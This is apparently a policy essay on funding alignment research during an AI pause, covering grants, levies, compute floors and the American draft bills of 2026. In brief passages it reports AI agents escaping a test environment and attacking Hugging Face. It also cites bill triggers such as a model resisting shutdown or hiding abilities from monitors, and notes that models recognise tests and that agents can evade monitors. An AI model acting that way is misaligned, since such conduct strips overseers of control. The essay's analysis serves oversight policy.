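Foundations publish the clearest figures. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mostly gives away the money of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

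The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers, lists ten funders besides Coefficient. Together, the eleven gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these numbers are guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, for example, is twice its growth in the first half of the year. Some money is counted twice because large funders give to small ones. The bulletin also puts Coefficient's 2025 grants at $400 million, almost $50 million more than Coefficient's own figure.

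These totals cover much more than alignment research, and nobody has published a figure for alignment alone. Coefficient's total includes computer security, training for newcomers to the field, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI's work on tracking AI progress. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for curing disease and for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. The bulletin assumes that about $250 million of the foundation's money will go to AI safety in 2026.

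Companies disclose even less. Five of the nine companies rated in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) returned a survey that asked how many technical staff worked mainly on safety. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Olson (2026) published a rough outside count of AI companies' safety staff in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, and notes that the count doesn't define safety work.

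Multiplying a headcount by a cost per person gives a very rough budget. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) multiplied the size of each company's safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and other overheads. The total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. At the highest cost the overview assumed, $600,000 a person, 373 people would cost about $220 million a year. At $1 million each, they would cost about $370 million.

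This method leaves out most of the compute, which is probably the largest expense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If OpenAI used 4% of that compute for safety research, worth about $2 billion, it would be contributing more than all the foundations in the bulletin combined. The true share could be much lower or much higher, and nobody outside the company can tell.

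In *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (2026), Finke tried to get around the secrecy by counting publications. A Gemini model sorted the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers into safety, capabilities and other work. The safety share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters replied that the count had missed a separate site where Anthropic puts much of its alignment work, and that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable. The second objection is more serious, because nobody can calculate the safety share of a lab's research without knowing how much research it does in total.

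| Spending | Amount | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations' AI safety grants, 2026 | About $1.8 billion expected | Partly guesses, with some money counted twice |
| Safety staff at four companies | Perhaps $220–370 million a year | An outsider's headcount times an assumed cost, without compute |
| Compute for safety research at companies | Unknown | No company publishes it |
| Britain's Alignment Project, first round | £27 million, or about $36 million | Published, but includes money from companies and foundations |
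| OpenAI's compute for all purposes, 2026 | About $50 billion | A commitment, not final spending |

At these rates, OpenAI spends as much on compute every 13 days as the foundations expect to give in a year. Much of that compute serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training in 2025, and half of $50 billion is still 14 times what the foundations expect to give.

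### Grants

In its 2023 brief, the Future of Life Institute asked governments to significantly increase public funding for three kinds of research: alignment, robustness (keeping systems in critical roles working in unexpected conditions), and methods for understanding how a model reaches its output. It did not specify an amount. It noted that the US National Science Foundation had set up AI institutes in many disciplines, but that none worked specifically on the large-scale risks of powerful AI.

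The best example of such a programme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and had expert reviewers and a moderation board examine the full proposals. It funded 60 projects, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science. The grants totalled £27 million, an average of about £450,000 each.

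That is a careful way to spend money, and it drew in people who had never worked for an AI company. It also shows how easily a grant programme stalls. When the UK AI Security Institute announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* page later said that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A missed round would be more harmful in a pause of one or two years. It could take up half of the available time, because a university group can't hire anyone until it knows it has a grant.

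Companies also provide some of the money. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, according to its announcement *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also support the project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its grant does not influence which projects get funded. There is no reason to doubt this for a single round, but a programme that depended on companies for much of its budget every year might hesitate to fund research that embarrassed those companies.

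### Budget shares and levies

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The target was ambitious at the time, and no government adopted it. If half of OpenAI's compute still goes to research and training, a third of that compute alone would be worth about $8 billion in 2026.

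Companies can easily promise to fund alignment research, but it is hard to check that they do. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team to work on aligning superintelligence. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team never received close to that share. A legal duty would be harder to drop, but companies would still keep their own accounts. They could count spending on spam filters as safety research, or move expensive capabilities research into a subsidiary so that their total research spending looked smaller.

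Under a levy, the government would charge each frontier developer a percentage of its revenue or its spending on compute, and an independent fund, rather than the companies, would distribute the proceeds. The industry has a small voluntary version, the AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with a little over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A levy of 1% on OpenAI's compute spending alone would raise 50 times that amount every year.

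During a pause, a levy on companies' revenue should hold up better than a levy on compute. Companies that have to stop their largest training runs may rent fewer chips, so a compute levy would bring in less just when the fund needed more, but they could keep selling existing models. The fund would also have to find enough projects worth funding. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $500 million would be about enough to fund all 800 of its applicants, including the more than 700 that reviewers turned down.

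Fist, Khan and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, prefer incentives in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are unsure whether slowing AI is worthwhile. If automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk, they would reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. One way to do this would be a tax credit for safety research, which would meet less resistance than a levy but require the tax office to decide what counts as safety research.

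| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the research | What someone has to check | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | Taxpayers | The funding agency | Whether grantees did the work | Too small and too slow |
| Required share of research budgets | Companies | Companies | Company accounts and the labels in them | Relabelling |
| Levy | Companies | An independent fund | Revenue or compute bills, then grantees' work | More money than good projects |
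| Compute floor | Companies | Companies, or nonprofits they donate to | What the chips are doing | Relabelling, or pointless use of chips |

### Whether public money should buy chips

The Existential Risk Observatory would not let public money for AI safety be spent on chips because it fears that public laboratories would end up speeding up AI development. Much of the research it wants needs few chips, such as work on whether and how AI might cause human extinction. It would leave technical alignment research to the AI companies.

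Most people who fund or do alignment research evidently disagree. The Alignment Project came with up to £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon, enough for experiments "beyond typical academic reach", according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that supports the project. The start-up Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for training open models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). OpenAI agrees with the Observatory that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs a lot of compute, but it considers independent work essential too.

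Resolution, a new alignment organisation, says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it needs computing power for AI systems that help with theory, and chips for small and medium experiments, but rules out large training runs. The Alignment Project's computing credits are also modest. At the chip prices used earlier, £5 million buys at most about 10^25 FLOP, or half of GPT-4's training run, and 60 projects have to share it. Each would get less than 2 × 10^23 FLOP on average, which is too little to start a rival to OpenAI.

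A levy would make the Observatory's fear more reasonable. If a fund spent $500 million a year on computing, it could buy roughly 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the same prices, or more than 35 times GPT-4's training run. A public laboratory with that much compute and ambitious staff might well want to build a better model next. The government could prevent this and still pay for compute by renting time on existing machines, capping the amount for each project, and applying the pause's training threshold to public researchers too. It would not need many new chips, since a halt to frontier training would leave companies with plenty to spare.

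Leaving technical alignment to the companies during a pause would be risky because they would have the strongest commercial reasons to declare the problem solved, and outsiders without compute could not repeat their experiments.

### A floor of 25%

A compute floor is a minimum share of a company's computing capacity that it must devote to a stated use. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed two floors at once, one for serving customers and one for safety research, with the second partly inspired by Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. The plan would slow AI development rather than pause it. In practice it would go roughly as follows:

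1. The government requires each frontier company to use about 5% of its compute for safety research or donate it to outside safety nonprofits. The share starts low so that little harm would follow even if a company spent all of it on capabilities.
2. The company publishes the results of everything it runs on that compute. It also publishes the code, apart from exceptions agreed beforehand, such as code that would reveal how a model is built.
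3. Safety researchers who want to keep more secret can appeal to outside auditors. The auditors see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities comes out.
4. The government adjusts these rules until they seem to produce safety research without much progress in capabilities, and then raises the floor to about 25%.
5. A separate floor requires the company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including training new models.

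The floor for customers needs its own rules because an AI company could sell computing time to a friendly firm, have that firm generate millions of worked examples, and buy them back as training data. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid AI companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on their customers' activity. Auditors inside the company would check that the customers are real.

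Consider a company with one million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than Epoch AI estimates Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Under the full plan, 700,000 would serve customers, 250,000 would do safety research and 50,000 would be left over. At 40% of full speed, the remaining chips would do

50,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 2 × 10^19 operations a second

and could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 ÷ (2 × 10^19) = 5 × 10^5 seconds, or about 5.8 days.

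The remaining chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, more than four times the size of GPT-4's training run, so a floor can't replace a threshold. Epoch AI has found that final training runs use only a small part of a company's research compute. A company left with 5% of its chips would probably cut back on experiments before giving up its next model, so the floor slows progress mainly by making experiments scarce. The threshold would also have to cover the safety chips, since 250,000 of them could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 28 hours.

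A rule set as a percentage also gets looser as companies buy chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year too. If a fleet kept growing at that rate, 5% of it would equal half of the original fleet after about 20 months. A company that now uses half of its chips for research would then have as many chips for unrestricted research as it has today. A limit on the number of leftover chips would avoid this.

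The 25% floor is more demanding than Bengio and Hinton's third, because it applies to all of a company's compute, including what its customers use. Five of every six chips not serving customers would be used for safety work. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments and companies first try a floor of 5–20% to find out whether this is practical, and work out the details of publication before they need the full version.

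### Telling alignment from capabilities research

A floor, a budget share and a tax credit all give companies a financial reason to call their work safety research. This is hard to manage because safety research often isn't clearly separate from capabilities research. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists training models with human feedback among OpenAI's contributions to safety. That training made models better at doing what people ask, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

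Public grants have the same problem. In one of the 60 projects in the UK's Alignment Project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of the method that adjusts a model's parameters in training more predictable, so that developers could steer a model towards aligned behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute says they will also test whether a change to the model's structure can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, a grant for alignment will have reduced the FLOP needed for a given ability, which weakens a compute threshold.

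A regulator could judge such a project by its purpose, its topic or its effects. The project would qualify by purpose, because the researchers presumably want safer models, but a company could claim that purpose for any project. A list of approved topics is harder to abuse, though somebody would have to decide whether to include training methods. Including them would give companies a large loophole, but excluding them would end funding for this project, which might be valuable. Judging by effects is the fairest, but the effects appear only after the computation is finished. It also requires good measures of alignment, and these become unreliable when models recognise that they are being tested.

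Companies could also count product safety work as alignment research. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their safety teams, it told them to separate immediate product safety, such as filters against misuse, from forward-looking research. Z.ai's team of ten or more works on product safety. OpenAI told the institute that it has a frontier reasoning model read the full conversations of its internal coding agents and raise an alarm when they seem to disobey. Monitoring like this protects people, and it could use perhaps enough compute to fill a large part of a 25% floor. But it is not research, so it should not count toward a floor meant to solve alignment.

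It helps to ask how much a mistake would cost. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety research on 25% of a company's compute advances capabilities as much as another 5% of open capabilities research would. If *r* is the proportion that spills over, the compute that in effect goes to capabilities is

5% + *r* × 25%

Under the group's assumption, *r* is 0.2 and the total is 10%. If half of the safety research spills over, the total is 17.5%. If the company cheats and does only capabilities research, it is 30%, which is bad but still less than the roughly half that OpenAI spent on research and training in 2025. The 70% floor for customers therefore accounts for most of the slowdown, however badly anyone draws the line between safety and capabilities research. But a badly drawn line would defeat the plan's other purpose, getting alignment research done.

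### Compulsory publication, or auditors

The publication rule is supposed to make the distinction matter less. Suppose a company has an idea for cutting the cost of training by 10%. If it tests the idea on its unrestricted chips, it can keep the result and gain an advantage. If it uses the safety chips, it pays for the whole experiment and its rivals get the result free. So it has little reason to cheat, and an inspector only has to check that the company published what it ran on the safety chips. The company would have to publish failed experiments too, which is useful because rivals learn a lot from knowing what not to try.

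The incentive is imperfect because a cheaper way to train is worth having even if everybody has it, particularly for the company with the most chips. The rule would also need a deadline for publication, or a company could use a discovery for a year before publishing it. Outsiders also may not be able to do much with published code that depends on secret parts.

Compulsory publication would also make some of the research worse. The AI Futures Project concedes that a company might keep its production code and best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, so researchers would study models unlike the ones that matter. Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a way for agents to evade a monitor. Alignment tests may also stop working if descriptions of them end up in later models' training data. The appeals to auditors are meant to deal with such cases, but the auditors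 must still decide in each one whether secrecy serves safety or capabilities, so the rule only reduces how often that question comes up.

Fist and colleagues also want companies to share more about how AI progress works. They think the risks of doing so are manageable because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably know much of it already. But they oppose requiring this by law, and would limit legal duties to information about managing risk, such as incidents and safety plans. If rivals already know as much as Fist and colleagues think, compulsory publication would hurt companies less than they fear, though the companies' secrecy suggests they expect it to hurt them considerably.

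A more basic problem in a pause is that each published gain in efficiency lets developers get more out of a training run that stays under the compute threshold, and also helps people who are training in secret. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal to ban the publication of capabilities research makes sense for this reason. The AI Futures Project's rule would instead require companies to publish any capabilities discovery they made on their safety compute. That makes sense among competing companies, because secrecy makes capabilities research profitable and having to publish discourages it.

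The AI Futures Project considers another arrangement nearly as good. Auditors would check that a company uses its safety compute for safety research and estimate how much it could gain by using any insights about capabilities in its best models. If the gains were large, the government would change the floor. Nobody would have to publish, so a discovery could stay with the company that made it and the technical body that sets the threshold. For a pause, this arrangement looks better than publication. Researchers could still publish alignment results voluntarily, as many do now.

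The weakness of this approach is that it needs good auditors. Embedded evaluators already have some of the access they would need, but there are very few of them, and judging an idea's value is harder than reading a log. In the TASTE experiment, even experienced safety researchers often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. Auditors would do better at catching crude relabelling, such as a "safety" project whose staff, code and goals all came from the team that trains the next model. That may be enough at 5%, but at 25%, with billions of dollars at stake, companies would put more effort into disguising other work as safety research.

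### How fast the field can grow

If a government ordered a pause tomorrow and offered alignment researchers unlimited money, they could not spend it well for some time. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time. It now makes grants much faster, and a typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It also gave its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, to Resolution.

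Those are large sums for new organisations, but Resolution's grant has a sensible safeguard. The organisation gets a base of $108 million, and another $52 million only if it manages to hire people and needs the compute. A government could do the same on a larger scale, releasing money as teams grow rather than on a fixed date.

The Alignment Project gives some idea of how many good proposals are waiting for funding. Its reviewers shortlisted 101 of at least 800 applications for full review. Giving all 101 an average grant would have cost about £45 million, £18 million more than the round actually cost. So a government could perhaps have spent two-thirds more at once without lowering the standard for the shortlist, but not ten times more. It isn't known whether the 41 shortlisted proposals that weren't funded were turned down for their quality or for lack of money.

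People have argued for years about whether money or talent limits alignment research more. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* summarises one view, that donors can raise money quickly but good researchers take time to train, and mentors are even scarcer. The opposing view is that money pays for training, so a shortage of talent may result from an earlier shortage of money. Both views were reasonable in 2023. Now that the big funders have roughly tripled their giving in a year, time and mentors look like the tighter limits.

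The people working in the field are at least as hard to count as the money. In a discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), a commenter asked why one of its categories included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI, and the author explained that the share of staff working on safety at many organisations was a guess. Any government that wanted to fund the field's growth would first need a proper census of its workers, much as it would need one of chips.

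A pause could draw many new alignment researchers from the staff of the companies it stopped. By Bloomberg's count, about 10,600 people at four companies do not work on safety. If 5% of them moved to safety work, the companies' safety teams would more than double. Not all of these people are researchers, and some of those who are would rather join a start-up or wait for the pause to end. Those who did move would need to learn the subject from a few hundred colleagues who are busy with their own work. A company that raised the share it devotes to safety from a few per cent to 50% in one month would waste much of the effort, which is another reason to start with a low floor, before a pause if possible.

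Chips could become available much faster than people. Counting only their purchase price, spread over four years, the 250,000 safety chips in the example would cost about $1.9 billion a year, more than all the foundations in the bulletin expect to give in 2026. Small experiments could not use up that capacity. All 1,601 attempts in Chen and colleagues' study of automated alignment research, at half an hour of training each, took as much chip time as those 250,000 chips provide in about 12 seconds. Agents that do the research themselves use more. At about $22 an hour per agent, the price in the earlier study by Wen and colleagues, $1.9 billion would keep almost 10,000 agents working day and night for a year, and somebody would have to judge what they produced.

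Unlike grants, a high floor therefore favours research that uses a lot of compute, such as training large models to compare their behaviour, even when a proof or a careful small experiment would teach researchers more. Such research is also the most likely to make models more capable. A company should be able to meet part of its floor by paying for people and theory instead, at a fixed exchange rate between dollars and chip-hours.

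### Signs of waste

A government could detect some kinds of waste from the records that inspectors already keep. If a company runs huge, repetitive jobs in the last week of each reporting period, it is probably running them only to reach its quota. If its safety compute rises fivefold while the number of people working on safety stays the same, an auditor should ask whether the company has found a very good use for AI agents or has relabelled other work as safety work. In grant programmes, the warning signs are that salaries rise but the number of researchers does not, or that a fund starts accepting many more applications although their quality has not improved.

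Ordinary reporting catches the simplest failures. The UK AI Security Institute expects recipients of its Challenge Fund, a separate grant scheme, to report progress against financial and other measures and attend regular meetings. But honest alignment research that fails can look like waste. Resolution says it would count finding out why alignment is hard as a success. If funders punished negative results, researchers would avoid difficult questions and report small improvements on easy ones.

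It is harder to tell whether the research makes models better aligned. If scores rise on the tests that a company's researchers work with, but not on similar tests that an outside body has kept secret, the company is probably learning to pass its own tests. A better sign is that other laboratories reproduce a method and start using it on their own models, even at some expense. If two years of a 25% floor produced thousands of papers but no company trained or monitored its models differently as a result, the government would have good reason to spend the money elsewhere.

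## Passing the law and dealing with rivals

A public fund for alignment research needs money from the government's budget, and most of the other measures need legal powers that nobody may have yet. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could make its companies slow down today with almost no preparation. But it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress, including an agency that can compel audits. American law divides the powers roughly like this:

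| Measure | Power it needs | Who has that power |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for alignment research | Money from the federal budget | Congress |
| Levy on AI companies | A tax law | Congress, or a state for its own taxes |
| Registration and reports | A statute, or an order under the Defense Production Act | Congress and the states; the president |
| Limits on who may use a finished model | Export controls, which already exist | The Commerce Department |
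| Emergency shutdown of a model | A new statute | Congress |
| Licence to train, or prohibition threshold | A new statute | Congress, and possibly a state |
| Treaty | Ratification, and usually a law to carry it out | The president with two-thirds of the Senate, then Congress |

A president acting without Congress could start with export controls. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because the models were so good at hacking, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An 'AI Kill Switch'*. But export controls do not stop training, and the next president could lift them, so a halt meant to outlast one presidency needs a statute.

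### The American drafts of 2026

The draft laws that reached Congress or the public in 2026 differ most in who bears the burden of proof over whether the government can stop a model. The strictest requires a company to satisfy an agency, while the mildest requires the government to convince a court.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate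 death penalty". The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department, and a president who disliked the law could have the department approve weak rules within weeks.

It is less clear what the bill would prohibit. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The difference matters because the best current models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks.

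The bill also lists six "precursor" traits and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and that the sponsors say today's models can automate such research. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. If Reason, a libertarian magazine, has read the bill correctly, the bill goes well beyond a pause, which would leave existing systems in use. Companies would have to withdraw their best models or remove the trait, and it is hard to see how they could remove it without ruining the models for programming and science.

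Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. It would need to define the term, which the full bill uses once without defining. In March Sanders had proposed a bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. That would slow the growth of computing power but allow any amount of training in existing data centres.

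Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would let the government act once something has gone wrong. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

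- A model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model's unintended behaviour killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
- A model hid an ability, intention or action from a monitor.
- A model pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Concealment and unintended goals count even if they do no damage, so the secretary could act on a warning sign. An order would take effect at once. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. At that maximum, the smallest company the bill covers would lose a year's revenue in 25 days.

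The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that took more than $100 million of computing, at cloud prices, to develop. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 7 million chip-hours in a run of 10^25 FLOP cost $14 million, so $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. As chips get cheaper, the same sum buys more FLOP, so the threshold rises in compute terms when it needs to fall to keep up with better methods. The secretary would revise the definitions every year and could correct for this.

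Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not have covered that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing the agents when they escaped. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill also gives the secretary no express power to stop a company from training its next model, which is a bigger gap for a pause.

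Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that they are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable, since an order to OpenAI would not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's computers. His worry about minimum standards applies to almost every safety law, including those for cars and aircraft, which have still done a lot of good.

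The draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government much less power. According to an October 2026 report by The Next Web, officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but officials could hardly ever use the power to stop a training run, because a run is unlikely to pose an imminent risk when it starts. Once the risk was imminent, there might be no time for a hearing.

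Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei asked for considerably more. Under the five principles in his November essay, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them, frontier companies would have to do the following:

1. Assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Let government agencies or licensed outsiders test their models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
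3. Admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement similar to bank supervision.
4. Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. Stay below levels of capability set by an agency unless their safety and security had improved to match.

An "unacceptable" risk is much easier to show than an imminent one, and regulators could apparently act on it without going to court first. But Amodei gives no values for the capability levels, so readers can't tell how much the fifth principle would slow anyone down. Zvi supports the principles but doubts they would be effective. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he says Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy California's law and another for its real policy. Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), responded to the essay by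 saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better, and that he and Sanders already had a bill.

| Draft | What someone has to show | Who decides | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar | The company: that its system meets the new rules | A new department | General halt until the rules exist |
| Amodei's principles | Regulators: unacceptable risk, or capability without matching safety | A qualified agency | Halt for a company that fails |
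| Lieu and Moran | The government: that a serious incident has happened | The Secretary of Homeland Security, with courts afterwards | No express power to stop it |
| Anthropic's draft | The government: imminent catastrophic risk | A court, beforehand | No general halt |

Only Sanders and Casar's bill would impose a pause, and it is unlikely to pass. Lieu's bill is still in committee, though he wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January. Lotz (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. But President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

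A federal law could also make a pause harder by overriding state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, and both Lieu and Amodei want federal rules to be a minimum. Overriding state laws may matter a good deal if Congress does nothing else, because the AI Futures Project thinks a state government could enforce some of its proposals for slowing AI.

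### Waiting before a model helps build the next

Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would apply only to work on making future models more capable. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Under Anthropic's own 14-day version, the company has to confirm that a new model is safe to use internally before the model can do the exempt work, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

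The wait slows a company less than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster. In a 90-day wait, the company does the amount of work that the new model would have allowed in

90 ÷ 1.2 = 75 days

so it loses 15 days. The 14-day wait costs it a little over two. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the losses would be 45 days and seven days. The rule therefore slows companies more as AI contributes more to research, which is the situation that worries Amodei, but even then it does not stop them. The main benefit of Anthropic's version is that people get two weeks to study a model before it influences its successor.

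A law would have to close some gaps. Anthropic counts the wait from the end of training, but a model can be useful before then, so the wait should cover unfinished versions too. Companies could also improve their models in small steps. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If each model in such a series is only slightly better than the last, none may count as "much more capable", so regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

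### Agreements between companies

Amodei wants companies to set common standards while Congress deliberates. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as conceding that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bars rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to hold back better products could look very much like an agreement to restrict supply, even if the companies made it for safety reasons.

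Companies take less risk under competition law by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing not to train one before a certain date. A company can also stop on its own, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but it then has no assurance that its rivals will stop too. Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law. It could also impose the same limit on every company, so that they would not need to agree on one themselves.

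The White House Accord on Super Intelligence avoids the problem by not limiting development. (The name comes from a presidential order of the same day that renamed AI "super intelligence" in government usage, and is unrelated to the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban.) IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists the signatories as Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promises to control what its models can do during training and deployment, which includes keeping them from hacking, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor then assesses the safeguards, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

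The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the accord leaves open turning the promises into law later.

### Whether China would take the lead

The main objection to an American pause is that China would use it to get ahead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because a halt would give Chinese developers nothing new to copy. MIRI estimates that China would catch up in about six months. If the United States halted for a year and China kept going, the two countries would be level at the end of the year by the AI Futures Project's estimate, but China would have been ahead for about six months by MIRI's.

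Neither figure allows the halt of several decades that MIRI has in mind, so MIRI proposes a treaty. The AI Futures Project would also prefer an agreement with China, but it gives several reasons for the United States to slow down without waiting for one. China might follow, because its leaders also want AI to be safe. If it doesn't, the United States would still gain experience useful for a later agreement, and it could speed up again if China came close to catching up.

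Another reason is theft. American companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race ahead, China may soon steal what they build. If they slowed down and put the effort into security, the American lead might even be larger by the time AI surpasses people.

As an illustration, the group supposes that AI developed at full speed has a 75% chance of taking over irreversibly, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. With numbers like these, using most of the lead for safety work is worthwhile. Somebody who puts the chance as low as Nora Belrose did might prefer to keep the lead. The disagreement about China is therefore partly about how dangerous AI is, and better estimates of the lead would not settle it.

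The plan to speed up again also has weaknesses. The government would need to know how close China was, including what Chinese companies had not released. It would then be asking American companies to hurry just when their models were most dangerous. That would still be better than having hurried all along, provided the companies had used the extra time well.

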